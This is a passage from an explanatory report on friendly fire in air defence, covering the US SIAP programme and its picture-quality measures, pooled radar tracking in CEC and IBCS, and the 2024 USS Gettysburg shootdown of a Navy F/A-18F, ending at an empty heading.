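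By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and was teaching operators to question the system's labels. It had also accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change. But it had not made the courses much longer, and Hawley doubted that anyone could reliably supervise a machine that rarely needs correcting. In Hawley's view, a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

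Patriot came under suspicion again in 2026, when friendly fire brought down three US F-15s over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, while anonymous officials blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Until investigators determine what shot the aircraft down, the incident cannot be counted as a failure of the changes made after 2003.

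## Did the US program for a single integrated air picture succeed?

The Pentagon's Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) program did not achieve its goal of giving every US ship, battery and radar plane the same single track, with one number and one label, for each object in the air. The program had been running for three years when Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Its joint office closed in fiscal year 2010, and the Navy and Air Force budget papers do not record any service putting the program's common tracking software into operational use. The program did improve some data-link rules, and it produced a set of measures that engineers still use.

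### What the exercises found

The problem was well known before the Patriot incidents. Philip Coyle, a former director of testing at the Pentagon, recalled that joint tests in the early 1990s had found communications problems when air-defense systems tried to identify aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The same article reports that the Army admitted in a briefing that too few aircraft had been positively identified during exercises in the Middle East.

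The services tested their systems together in exercises run by the All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team (ASCIET). The 2000 exercise lasted twelve days and used bases in Georgia and ranges over the sea near Jacksonville, Florida. It was about as large as the 1999 exercise, according to the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, Budget Item Justification*.

The Pentagon classified the scores from 1999, but Masinsin (2000), a Marine major, gave traffic-light ratings based on them in *The Single Integrated Air Picture*. He rated clarity and identity continuity red, meaning that problems with them seriously harmed the mission. Operators saw many dual tracks, and labels did not stay with their aircraft. Some identified tracks went back to "unknown" when a radar lost them, and some friendly tracks became attached to hostile groups. Completeness was yellow, and agreement between units was slightly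 better or worse than yellow depending on whether the aircraft were over land or water. These are one officer's judgments, and readers cannot check them against the classified scores, but four years later the Defense Science Board described similar problems in Iraq.

Masinsin also shows that one unit had labelled track 1057 hostile while an AWACS plane had labelled it unknown. Unreliable data links may be one reason for such conflicts. In undated figures for the cruiser USS Horne, its Link 11 connection to other units worked 80% of the time at best and less than 15% at worst, depending on the radio frequency.

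### A common software model

*Implementing the JBMC2 Roadmap*, a briefing by the program's deputy director, calls the causes of conflicting pictures "deadly sins" (Dutchyshyn, 2005). They included the lack of a common time standard, navigation errors, poor tracking and inaccurate track quality values. No service could fix these alone, because a ship with perfect software would still receive bad tracks from other units.

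The joint engineering effort began in 2000. In 2001, GAO, Congress's auditor, urged the Pentagon in *Combat Identification Systems* to manage its combat identification work more firmly, and the Pentagon agreed with every recommendation. GAO cited an estimate that friendly fire caused about 24% of deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, although most of the incidents were between ground forces.

The program's first stage, Block 0, consisted of four changes to the data-link standard, according to a U.S. Air Force budget document. Block 1 was more ambitious. A U.S. Navy budget document lists its aims as fewer dual tracks, better combat identification, more network capacity and a better picture of ballistic missiles.

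The engineers at first planned to write one detailed specification for every weapon system, but they came to see this as too risky and "exorbitantly expensive", according to *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP)*, a briefing by the program's director (Fairbairn, 2006). Written specifications were also part of the original problem. They were ambiguous, so each contractor built something slightly different.

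The office therefore wrote its specification as software, which it called the Integrated Architecture Behavior Model. Engineers used an executable modelling language to describe how a unit should handle tracks, without tying the description to any particular machine. Each service would use the model to create programs for its own equipment, with an extra layer of software to connect the model to existing radars and data links. Testers would then compare the finished system's behavior with the model's. Fairbairn called the model a "software jig", after the tool that holds a workpiece so that every copy comes out the same. The first systems due to use at least part of the model included Aegis, AWACS, the Patriot radar and the Army's IBCS.

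The model could have removed disagreements caused by two computers applying different rules to the same data, but it would also have made the units' errors more alike. If the common rules merged two aircraft's tracks in some unusual situation, every unit that held the same data would merge them, and nobody would see a conflicting picture.

### How the program scored a picture

The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defined eight qualities of an air picture and gave formulas for them. To use the formulas, scorers first try to match each track to a real object, and they call a track that matches nothing "spurious".

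Suppose ten aircraft are flying near a destroyer, a Patriot battery and an AWACS plane. The destroyer tracks eight of them. Two of the eight have dual tracks and there is one spurious track, so the destroyer holds eleven tracks in all. Of the eight aircraft, it has labelled five correctly and one wrongly, and has left two as unknown.

| Measure | Formula | Destroyer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Aircraft tracked ÷ aircraft present | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
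| Clarity (ambiguity) | Tracks matched to aircraft ÷ aircraft tracked | 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 |
| Clarity (spurious tracks) | Spurious tracks ÷ all tracks | 1 ÷ 11 = 9% |
| Identity completeness | Aircraft given an identity ÷ aircraft tracked | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
| Identity correctness | Aircraft labelled correctly ÷ aircraft tracked | 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% |
| Identity clarity | Aircraft with both right and wrong labels ÷ aircraft tracked | 0 ÷ 8 = 0% |

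A perfect picture would score 100% on completeness and on the next two identity percentages, 1 on ambiguity, and zero on the other two measures.

Continuity is about whether an aircraft keeps its track number. The main formula gives the rate at which numbers change:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j (n_j - 1)}{\sum_j t_j}$$

Here *t* is how long the unit tracked aircraft *j*, and *n* is the smallest number of track numbers that covers that time. If the destroyer tracks its eight aircraft for half an hour each, and one is given three track numbers in turn while the others keep one each, the rate is two changes in four hours, or 0.5 an hour. A second formula adds up the duration of each aircraft's longest unbroken track and divides by the total time the aircraft were flying.

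Position accuracy is the root mean square of the distances between the *N* matched tracks and the aircraft they represent:

$$PA = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i^2}$$

If nine of the destroyer's ten matched tracks are 100 meters off and the tenth is 2,000 meters off, the score is about 640 meters. Squaring the errors makes one bad track count heavily, which is reasonable because a computer is likely to match a badly placed track to the wrong aircraft.

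The eighth quality, commonality, compares units with one another:

$$CM = \frac{N_C}{N_S}$$

*N<sub>S</sub>* is the number of matched tracks that at least one unit holds, and *N<sub>C</sub>* is the number that all units hold with the same track number, position and label. If the three units hold twelve tracks between them and agree fully on six, commonality is 50%. The test for "the same position" was loose, with a default altitude tolerance of 20,000 feet either way. If one unit had put Iran Air Flight 655 at 12,000 feet and another at 7,800, they would have counted as agreeing on its altitude.

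### Perfect agreement on a wrong label

Now suppose all three units track all ten aircraft perfectly. Seven are friendly, two are airliners and one is an enemy. The destroyer labels one airliner hostile and sends the label over the data link. In the first case below, the other two units accept it. In the second, the AWACS crew keeps the correct label, "neutral".

| | Commonality | Identity correctness, all aircraft | Identity correctness, airliners |
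|---|---|---|---|
| All three units label the airliner hostile | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| AWACS keeps the correct label | 90% | 93% | 67% |
| All three units label it neutral | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the AWACS crew gets the label right, correctness rises but commonality falls. If every unit shared the same wrong label for each of the ten aircraft, commonality would be 100% and correctness would be zero. Commonality measures only whether the labels match, so a program meant to reduce fratricide has to measure correctness separately, as the SIAP System Engineering Task Force did. The task force also scored friendly, hostile and neutral aircraft separately. An overall score of 90% does not sound alarming, even though every unit in the first case is ready to treat one of the two airliners as an enemy.

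But scorers can judge correctness only if they know what each aircraft really is. In an exercise, instruments on the aircraft can provide this information. The task force thought that scorers without such instruments could still estimate most of the qualities by comparing different units' pictures or by checking whether a unit's own picture was consistent over time. That works reasonably well for dual tracks and track numbers. For identity, scorers using these methods would give the first case a perfect score and mark down the second. In a war, commanders can usually only compare pictures, and the disagreement in the second case might be their only sign that the airliner has a wrong label.

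The measures would also have missed parts of the earlier incidents. Identity correctness counts only real objects, so a ghost labelled "ballistic missile", like the one that may have led to Lieutenant White's death, would not lower it. It would count only in the spurious score, which the task force admitted was hard to measure when uncontrolled civil aircraft were nearby. The scorers took their data from each unit's computer, not from what operators read or said. Aboard USS Vincennes, the scorers would have recorded the correct altitude while the crew was reporting a descent.

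The requirements were unfinished in 2003. The combat identification requirement was meant to limit how long identification could delay a weapon, but it gave the limit as a placeholder, "XX seconds".

### How the program ended

In March 2006 the Navy's leadership ordered the common model installed in Aegis ships, E-2 radar planes and ships with the Ship Self-Defense System, according to the U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010). The JROC, the council of senior officers that approves joint requirements, approved the requirements for SIAP in September 2007. By then the program also had working versions of the model.

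Less than two years later, the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2009) described SIAP in the past tense. The Secretary of Defense had told the joint office to oversee a "Joint Track Manager" instead, which the Army and Navy would develop step by step from existing technology. The office's planned budget for 2010 was $34.9 million, with nothing after that. A U.S. Air Force (2010) document shows a $20 million cut to that budget, more than half the total.

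The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) confirmed that the office's work was ending. The follow-on plan was to connect the Army's new fire-control network to the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, which pools raw radar data among ships and aircraft, and to field a first version in 2014. A demonstration in 2011 would test whether the two networks could exchange measurements, but the Air Force said it was not meant to assess performance.

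The U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (February 2011) stated that "no Air Force requirement exists" for SIAP in the coming fiscal year. The Army and Navy were to "harvest" whatever they could use from the common model.

The U.S. Navy put the total cost of its SIAP budget line at $362 million. Its plans for 2010 listed faults it still had to correct in existing systems, including problems with matching tracks between links, managing identity labels and handling Mode 5 IFF. Some of these faults had led to the program ten years earlier.

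Some of the work reached the fleet. CNA describes a team that improved the rules for sharing and processing air-picture data, and ships and aircraft widely adopted the changes. One of its analysts, Symborski, saw multiple tracks correlate at a Marine air operations center during a 2004 exercise. The Block 0 changes may have caused this, but CNA gives no figures, and there seem to be no public scores for the same units before and after the changes. It is therefore impossible to tell how much the picture improved or whether fratricide became less likely.

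### Why it fell short

Masinsin argued in 2000 that the problem was "not technological" but that the services' purchasing commands did not want to spend research money on a requirement the JROC had not approved. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the JROC approved the requirement in 2007 and the Navy had been spending heavily on it. Masinsin was also writing before engineers had tried to build the model, and so could not have known how hard it would be.

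Differing standards explain why the pictures conflicted. More than fifteen data-link protocols were in use, and Link 16 had eight identity categories, about twice as many as Link 11. A track that one unit sent as "suspect" could arrive as "hostile" or "unknown", or not appear at all. Even systems that used the same standard could differ, because some changes to it were optional. In one operation, systems that lacked one of these changes could not show where a ballistic missile would land. The office that tested compliance could not stop a service from fielding a system that failed its tests. The common model was a sensible response to these problems, so they do not explain why it failed.

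Old equipment probably mattered more. Fairbairn listed limited computing power and bandwidth among the program's main challenges, along with meeting a schedule that depended on several organizations. The Navy had to write separate connecting software for its radars, IFF equipment and data links, and could install the model only when a ship or aircraft was due for an upgrade. Each service had its own upgrade schedule and paid for its own systems. A service that installed the model early would have paid for it while most of its partners were still sending it tracks from the old software.

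The combination of expensive retrofits and separate budgets best fits the record and explains why the Pentagon turned to the Army and Navy programs that were already replacing old equipment. But the budget papers do not give the Secretary's reasons, and a technical failure in the model could have contributed without appearing in them.

Even a fully successful SIAP would have had trouble identifying aircraft. Masinsin thought the biggest weakness in combat identification was that only a few specialized units could recognize an aircraft that did not cooperate. Their operators reported the identification by voice, and someone else typed it into the data link. SIAP could have kept that label attached to the right aircraft on every screen, but the label would still have depended on one unit's judgment and on someone entering it correctly.

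### What the US military pursues now

No single program has taken over SIAP's goal. As of 2026, the Army is pursuing it through IBCS and the Navy through the Cooperative Engagement Capability, while Link 16 still carries tracks between the services. Stevens's *Single Integrated Air Picture* describes Link 16 as the main network all the services use to build such a picture. Several of SIAP's measures have also outlasted its office and are included in Stone Soup, an open-source software library for testing tracking methods, which requires users to supply the true positions.

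The Pentagon's broadest effort is Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which is meant to analyze data from land, sea, air, space and computer networks so that commanders can decide faster. The Air Force's part of it is the Advanced Battle Management System, a network for connecting sensors and weapons. In 2020 GAO found that the Air Force had begun developing the system without a cost estimate or other parts of a business case. GAO also warned that it was unclear who had authority to make decisions across the organizations involved. SIAP had a joint office and an approved requirement, but it still could not get every service to install the same software.

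## Does pooling raw radar data across a force reduce fratricide?

Pooling radar measurements gives ships and missile batteries more accurate and continuous tracks, which should prevent some of the friendly fire that begins with a tracking error. It helps much less when the track is right but the identity label is wrong. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) and the US Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) both pool measurements. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, covered both systems in its annual reports for 2016, 2024 and 2025, but its public entries give no figures for how often crews mislabelled or fired at friendly aircraft.

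### How ships compute one track together

On Link 11 or Link 16, the ship with the best track of an aircraft sends the other ships its finished track, which uses none of their radar data. Ships with the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) send one another their radar measurements. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), written by staff of the Johns Hopkins laboratory that conceived the system in the early 1970s, explains how it works.

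Once a ship's radar has at least a tentative track of an object, it passes each measurement of range, bearing and elevation to a computer called the Cooperative Engagement Processor. A dedicated radio network then sends the measurement to the other units. The network's antennas form narrow beams that connect two units at a time. Every unit calculates the same schedule for these connections, and atomic clocks synchronize the units to within microseconds. If two ships lose contact, others relay the data between them.

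Each receiving ship's processor corrects for misalignment between the radars, matches the measurement to a track and updates that track. Because every ship runs the same software on the same data, they should all produce the same composite track with the same track number. The ships don't need to decide which of them has reporting responsibility.

The processor gives more weight to more accurate measurements. In the simplest case, where the errors are independent, the combined position is

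$$x = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the position that sensor *i* measures and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is that sensor's typical error. Suppose a cruiser can fix an aircraft's north–south position to within 500 meters and a destroyer can fix it to within 50. If the destroyer places the aircraft 300 meters north of where the cruiser does, the combined position is 297 meters north of the cruiser's figure, with an error just under 50 meters. But if the destroyer's radar is a kilometer off and its software still assumes an error of 50 meters, the composite track on every ship will be wrong by almost a kilometer.

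Pooling measurements also makes it easier to avoid double counting. CEC records and can display which unit contributed each update to a track, so a relayed copy need not be counted as new evidence.

A second ship can fill a gap in the first ship's coverage. Suppose a mountain hides an aircraft from the cruiser for 40 seconds. At 250 meters per second, the aircraft flies 10 kilometers in that time. If it turns 30 degrees just after it disappears, it will end up about 5 kilometers from where the cruiser's computer predicts. The computer could then assign the old track and its label to another aircraft. If the destroyer can see behind the mountain, its measurements keep the track on the right aircraft.

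A second viewing angle can also separate two aircraft, because radars usually measure distance more precisely than direction. If two jets fly side by side, one kilometer apart and 100 kilometers from the cruiser, the cruiser may receive a single merged echo, because a radar beam 1.5 degrees wide covers about 2.6 kilometers at that distance. A destroyer off to one side, in line with both jets, can tell them apart because one is a kilometer farther away than the other. If one is a friend and the other an enemy, each can then have its own track and label.

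Pooling radar data also gives crews more time. If an aircraft approaches at 250 meters per second, a ship 30 nautical miles closer to it may detect it almost four minutes before the ship behind could. That time could matter a great deal if crews use it to identify the aircraft before firing.

### Where the identity label comes from

CEC adds IFF replies to the composite track as another kind of measurement. This helps when an aircraft's fuselage blocks its antenna from one ship but not from another. Suppose 5% of friendly aircraft have a dead transponder, and each ship has a separate 5% chance of missing a reply from a working one. A single ship would get no reply from 9.8% of friendly aircraft, and three ships together would get none from 5.0%. Adding more ships would barely reduce that figure, because almost all the silent aircraft have dead transponders.

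CEC turns the evidence into a label using what the Navy calls identification doctrine, a set of rules that an operator on one designated ship can enter for the whole network. The rules use an aircraft's speed, its position relative to borders and airways, and its IFF codes. Every unit then applies them to its own copy of the composite track. During a missile test in 1994, the rules labelled most of the tracks near Puerto Rico "unknown assumed friendly". The ship due to fire labelled the target drone "unknown assumed enemy" just after the drone's launch. The crews expected to shoot at drones, so the test did not show whether the rules could identify an unexpected enemy.

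A mistake in the identification rules affects every ship at once. For example, a rule might label an aircraft "assumed enemy" if it is outside the airways, approaching at more than 350 knots and not sending a military IFF reply. An airliner that detours around a thunderstorm could meet all three conditions. Five CEC ships would then give it the same wrong label, and a captain might take this as agreement among five crews, even though the other four labels add no evidence to the first.

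The Johns Hopkins article describes the ships as building their pictures "independently", meaning that each ship does its own calculation. An independent check would need other evidence, such as a fighter pilot's view of the aircraft or an air traffic controller's knowledge of the flight.

Common rules also hide the disagreement that might have exposed the mistake, and SIAP's common software model would have had this effect. But different rules produce many pointless conflicts, which crews may learn to ignore. Common rules are therefore reasonable, provided that someone still looks for errors the ships share.

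CEC makes it easier to check a track than a data link that sends only finished tracks. From most consoles, an operator can call up the sensors contributing to a track, the track's history and the rules that apply. This might show that only one radar has detected the object, or that an alarming label is based on a rule about airways. But the designers also made CEC run almost entirely by itself and saw it as an advantage that no ship needed an extra operator, so any checking falls to people who already have other work.

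Pooled IFF data is useful only if the computer attaches it to the right track. Failures to match IFF data to CEC tracks were part of the background to USS Gettysburg's attack on friendly aircraft in 2024.

CEC also lets a ship launch a missile and guide it with another ship's measurements, which the Navy calls engagement on remote data. This helps against a low-flying missile hidden by the horizon or by jamming. But the firing ship may never detect the target itself, so if the composite track is wrong, its crew may have no radar data of their own to check it against.

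### The Navy's test record

The 1994 tests involved the carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower, four other ships and a relay aircraft. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* reports that every unit with CEC built an identical picture of tracks and labels off Virginia, in one of the busiest air corridors in the United States. The ships also tracked targets hidden by jamming, because the jamming did not affect every ship equally.

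Near Puerto Rico, the cruiser USS Anzio made the first engagement on remote data, using measurements from USS Cape St. George. The target was a fairly easy one at high altitude, and the test team had put Anzio in a mode that forced it to rely on the other ship. In harder trials with sea-skimming drones and heavy jamming, the missiles came close enough to destroy their targets "in almost all cases", though the article does not give the number of shots. Its writers were describing their own laboratory's invention, but intercepts are difficult with a poor track, so the results are good evidence that the tracking worked. The article does not report how many labels were correct.

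The laboratory expected an operational evaluation in 1998, but the Navy postponed it after CEC and new Aegis software failed to work together properly aboard the cruisers Hue City and Vicksburg. CEC's design made such problems likely because, although its processors ran common software, each type of combat system needed its own software to connect to them. Two ships could therefore compute the same composite track but handle it differently once it reached the rest of their equipment.

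CEC reached full operational capability in 2005, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). In 2016 DOT&E judged from preliminary results that the version on newer Aegis ships was still effective. But it found that under certain conditions some CEC messages did not reach every unit, which left ships with inconsistent pictures and could affect their aim. Identical software produces identical tracks only if every ship receives the same data. In the same tests, an older Aegis ship supplying tracks put an unnecessary load on the network.

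CEC could not use measurements from the main radar on the E-2D, the Navy's carrier-based radar plane, until the plane's own computer had created a track. The network could therefore miss early detections that would have been useful when combined with other units' data. DOT&E listed this among the faults the Navy had not yet corrected.

Later tests added little because ships and equipment were often unavailable. In December 2023 the Navy tested CEC on the new Zumwalt class of destroyers, but a supporting unit's equipment broke down, according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*. The breakdown kept testers from evaluating how well CEC distributed data, one of their main aims. In March 2025 the cruiser USS Chosin carried out tracking exercises with the destroyer USS Mustin, but mechanical and electrical problems aboard Chosin shortened the test. Maintenance and competing demands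 prevented the tests planned for the carrier Gerald R. Ford.

As a result, in March 2026 DOT&E still had too little data to judge the effectiveness of the three CEC versions used on Zumwalt destroyers, Ford-class carriers and ships with a recent Aegis upgrade. It expected the Navy to finish testing them in fiscal year 2028. CEC may work well on these ships, but good results from one combat system may not apply to another, as the Navy learned in 1998. The Department of Defense's *CEC MSAR* (2023) also lists versions for Australian and Japanese ships, which have to connect to those navies' equipment.

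### The Army's fire-control network

Under IBCS, Patriot radars and launchers are not tied to individual batteries, so crews no longer have to rely mainly on their own radar, as they did in 2003. The Army's Integrated Fire Control Network links Patriot radars and launchers, along with smaller Sentinel air-surveillance radars, to command posts called engagement operations centers. Mobile relays extend the network's reach. If an enemy jams or deceives one radar, IBCS can combine data from several into a composite track of the real target, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication.

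IBCS performed badly in its first major test with soldiers, from March to May 2016. DOT&E had warned the Army that the system was not ready. For most of the long test runs, the screens showed several false tracks when only one test aircraft was flying, and the operators struggled to find the real one. IBCS could not work effectively on Link 16 and had serious problems with dual tracks and with selecting which network should report an object.

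Sharing tracks across a network can increase the number of false tracks each crew sees. The Johns Hopkins engineers warned in 1995 that a rate of false tracks acceptable on one ship was often too high for a whole network. If ten radars each produce two false tracks an hour and share them all, every crew sees twenty an hour. CEC therefore had extra processing to filter them out. DOT&E does not explain what caused the false tracks in the Army's test, so a software fault unrelated to pooling is also possible.

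IBCS was also unreliable. It had a 6% chance of running for 72 hours without a failure that stopped the system, and the Army required 90%. If failures occurred at a constant average rate, they came about 26 hours apart on average, while the requirement amounts to about 680 hours. Workstations froze during simulated battles, and a typical repair took 13 minutes. The soldiers also could not coordinate effectively with the commanders who held identification and engagement authority, so in a real battle a crew might have to make those decisions alone.

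The Army put its production decision on hold in August 2016. A year later, soldiers used IBCS in 26 simulated air battles, followed by a 72-hour run with 18 more. CSIS's *Army Tests Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System (IBCS)*, which relied partly on a statement by the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, reported that the software faults had been fixed.

The next large user test took place in New Mexico in 2020. IBCS combined data from Patriot and Sentinel radars to track two low-flying cruise missile targets through mountains, and Patriot missiles hit both. The Army general in charge of the modernization program said the difference from 2016 was "like night and day", according to Defense News' *Army missile defense battle command system takes out cruise missile threats*. DOT&E agreed that the software was more stable and the hardware more reliable, although pandemic travel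 restrictions had kept its staff from watching. But in some trials, different operations centers had inconsistent air pictures. The simulators for Patriot radars and launchers also had faults, which made it harder to judge how well IBCS would perform in battle.

The Army split the 2022 operational test into two phases because of known software faults, and the first phase revealed more, DOT&E reported that year. The program changed the software before the second phase, which ended in October. According to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, the testing was adequate for an evaluation, but the results are classified. In April 2023 the Pentagon approved full-rate production and a conditional release to one test battalion in the United States. The Army declared an initial operational capability a few weeks later, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Poland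 ordered IBCS in 2018 to control its own Patriots and has since fielded the system with its first batteries.

A follow-on test began in June 2025, later than planned because of problems with the simulations of enemy attacks. It was meant to help the Army decide whether to give IBCS to its regular Patriot battalions and whether to field it in Europe and the Pacific. DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* calls a successful missile test on 2 October 2025 the culmination of this work. But DOT&E reported in March 2026 that some of the simulated battles had to be rerun, so it could not complete its assessment until early 2026 at the earliest. The simulations matter for fratricide because live tests involve only a few aircraft and missiles, while a crowded battle offers many more chances to confuse them.

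According to DOT&E, the test campaign planned for 2026 was to be the first chance to try several new radars and launchers together on one IBCS network. Each type of radar added gives the network another source of evidence and another set of measurements to align and match correctly.

### Which friendly-fire incidents could pooling prevent?

The earlier incidents had different causes, and pooled measurements would have helped with only some of them.

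| Cause of the mistake | Likely effect of pooling measurements |
|---|---|
| A radar loses an aircraft, and its track attaches to another one | Another radar may keep the track on the right aircraft |
| Misaligned radars produce two tracks of one aircraft | Better alignment may remove the extra track |
| A friendly aircraft's IFF reply does not reach one ship | Another ship may receive the reply |
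| A friendly aircraft's transponder is dead | Other radars may show where it came from, but there is still no reply |
| Interference makes two radars show a missile that is not there | A different type of radar may detect nothing at that position |
| An identification rule fits a harmless aircraft | Every unit applies the same wrong label |
| A crew misreports correct data | None |

A failed transponder and an overly broad identification rule both contributed to the Tornado's loss in 2003. A wider network might have shown the battery that other radars had tracked the aircraft on its way back from Iraq. But the same software could still have classified the aircraft as an attacking anti-radiation missile during its final descent, unless the rules gave weight to the earlier track.

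The case for pooling is stronger for the Navy F/A-18 shot down ten days later, if interference between Patriot radars created the false missile track. If a Sentinel radar had covered the same area and detected no missile, that would have been evidence against the track. But the software, or someone in the crew, would have had to take the lack of a detection into account. A system that only adds up detections could display the two Patriot reports and ignore the Sentinel.

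Measurements from USS Sides would only have confirmed correct data that the crew of USS Vincennes was not reading. However, using a single track number across the network might have prevented the confusion over track 4474.

### What supporters claim

The system's supporters mostly describe benefits that could reduce friendly fire indirectly. *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (Alexander, 2018), a briefing from the Navy office that runs the program, lists more accurate and continuous tracks, "consistent identification" and better decision-making time. The test record supports the claims about tracking. Ships with the same rules and data will identify a track the same way, at least when all the messages arrive, but that shared identification can still be wrong.

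The Johns Hopkins staff also argued that an identical picture would let allied forces coordinate more safely. This is plausible, since a ship that can see another ship's fighters and missile engagements is less likely to interfere with them. They cited tests in which ships had built the same picture, but did not compare mistakes with and without CEC. In 2025, NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships, instead emphasized more opportunities to fire, longer intercept ranges and faster reactions.

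In *Sensor Netting with Integrated Fire Control*, Grant (2002) proposed that networked radars might improve identification. A high-resolution radar can record how strongly different parts of an aircraft reflect its signal, giving a rough profile of the aircraft's shape. Profiles from several angles could distinguish types that look alike from one direction. Unlike a shared rule, this would give crews new evidence about an aircraft that does not answer IFF. Grant had managed the CEC program at Johns Hopkins, but the proposal described a possible use of sensor networks, not a result from the CEC tests. The profiles would identify only an aircraft's type, not its owner, though in 1988 that could have been enough to rule out an F-14.

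Forces may also use a better picture to take more risks. Navies keep friendly aircraft out of certain areas so that ships can fire there more safely. The Johns Hopkins staff thought these keep-out zones limited air defense, and they expected CEC to let fighters and ships' missiles operate in the same airspace, with decisions made target by target. That could stop more attackers, but every friendly pilot in the area would depend on being labeled correctly.

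The expected number of friendly aircraft labelled hostile is the number of friendly flights through the area multiplied by the chance of a wrong label. If 100 friendly aircraft a day pass through a missile zone and one in 10,000 is labelled hostile, the force will make one such mistake every 100 days on average. If pooling reduces the error rate to one in 50,000 but the commander then allows 1,000 flights a day, the mistakes will happen twice as often, once every 50 days, even though each flight is safer.

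## Why did USS Gettysburg fire on its own side's aircraft in 2024?

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew thought they were shooting at cruise missiles from the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The two aviators in one jet ejected just before the first missile destroyed it, and the second missile narrowly missed the other jet. Because of faults in the cruiser's IFF and data link, its screens did not show proof that the jets were friendly, and the operators on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. At least one person elsewhere in the strike group saw the jets marked as friendly, but the group's staff gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

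The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025 with the names, the punishments and many of the conclusions blacked out. The public record therefore consists mainly of passages quoted by journalists, a short official summary and a briefing by unnamed Navy officers. US Central Command at first mentioned only the jet that was lost. Breaking Defense's *Navy’s vice chief speaks out on friendly fire* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, said Gettysburg had fired on "F/A-18s", in the plural. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators later found the cruiser had also tracked a third friendly aircraft without firing at it.

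### A cruiser outside the planning

Gettysburg ran air defense for the whole strike group, as Vincennes had for its task force in 1988. The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that it was the first cruiser to go through a deep modernization, which made it the most advanced ship of its class in service. But it had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that, before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days. A member of the group's staff told investigators that they had worked down a list of tasks and never had time to try a different approach when something went badly.

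The cruiser entered the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later, Truman's aircraft took off at around 5 p.m. GMT for the group's first strike on the Houthis. Gettysburg had not helped plan the strike, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. Air Force Times reports that the group's air and missile defense commander had not fully approved the air wing's air-defense briefing, and that some units never received it. Crews need to know the procedures for returning aircraft because these help a ship identify them.

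The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones amid reports of more drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him and that he called his superiors to voice concern. The jet his ship later shot down was working as a tanker and had just refueled the second jet.

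### Why the jets appeared as "unknown"

Gettysburg had several ways to recognize the jets. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Air Force Times and The Washington Times (2025), investigators found problems with all of these:

| Source of information | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Link 16 | It went down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT, after repeated failures in earlier days |
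| IFF | It showed old replies, failed to show Mode 5 replies and failed to match IFF data to CEC tracks |
| The ship's own radar | It covered less of the sky while a helicopter was landing |
| The E-2D radar plane overhead | Its radar malfunctioned |
| Knowledge of who was still flying | Observers aboard believed that all friendly aircraft had landed |
| The watch team's experience of the night | A new shift took over while the jets were returning |

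Link 16 had been working again for more than two hours when Gettysburg fired at 11:25 p.m. GMT, so the cruiser was not cut off from the network as the Patriot battery was when it shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The link should have been showing the ship the position and identity that each jet on the network broadcasts about itself. Investigators listed a problem with these broadcasts among the ship's deficiencies, which suggests that the jets were sending them and the ship was failing to use them.

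Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes such a fault in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote months before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed people who knew parts of the story, so much of his account is unconfirmed. He says that three kinds of message were getting stuck in the Aegis software: the jets' position broadcasts, Mode 5 replies and reports from the ship's electronic-warfare operators. The investigation supports him on the first two. (He also mentions a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all, which would be a different explanation.)

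The IFF fault sometimes stopped the system from matching replies to CEC's composite tracks, so a friendly jet could be left unlabelled even if its reply reached the ship. Eyer believes that CEC was not working that night and that it would have prevented the mistake if it had been. The second claim is too strong, because CEC relies heavily on IFF to label tracks.

According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge before any missile launch and blocks the launch if the aircraft replies. If the software lost the reply, this last safeguard would have failed for the same reason the aircraft was originally mislabeled.

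### What the watch team did not know

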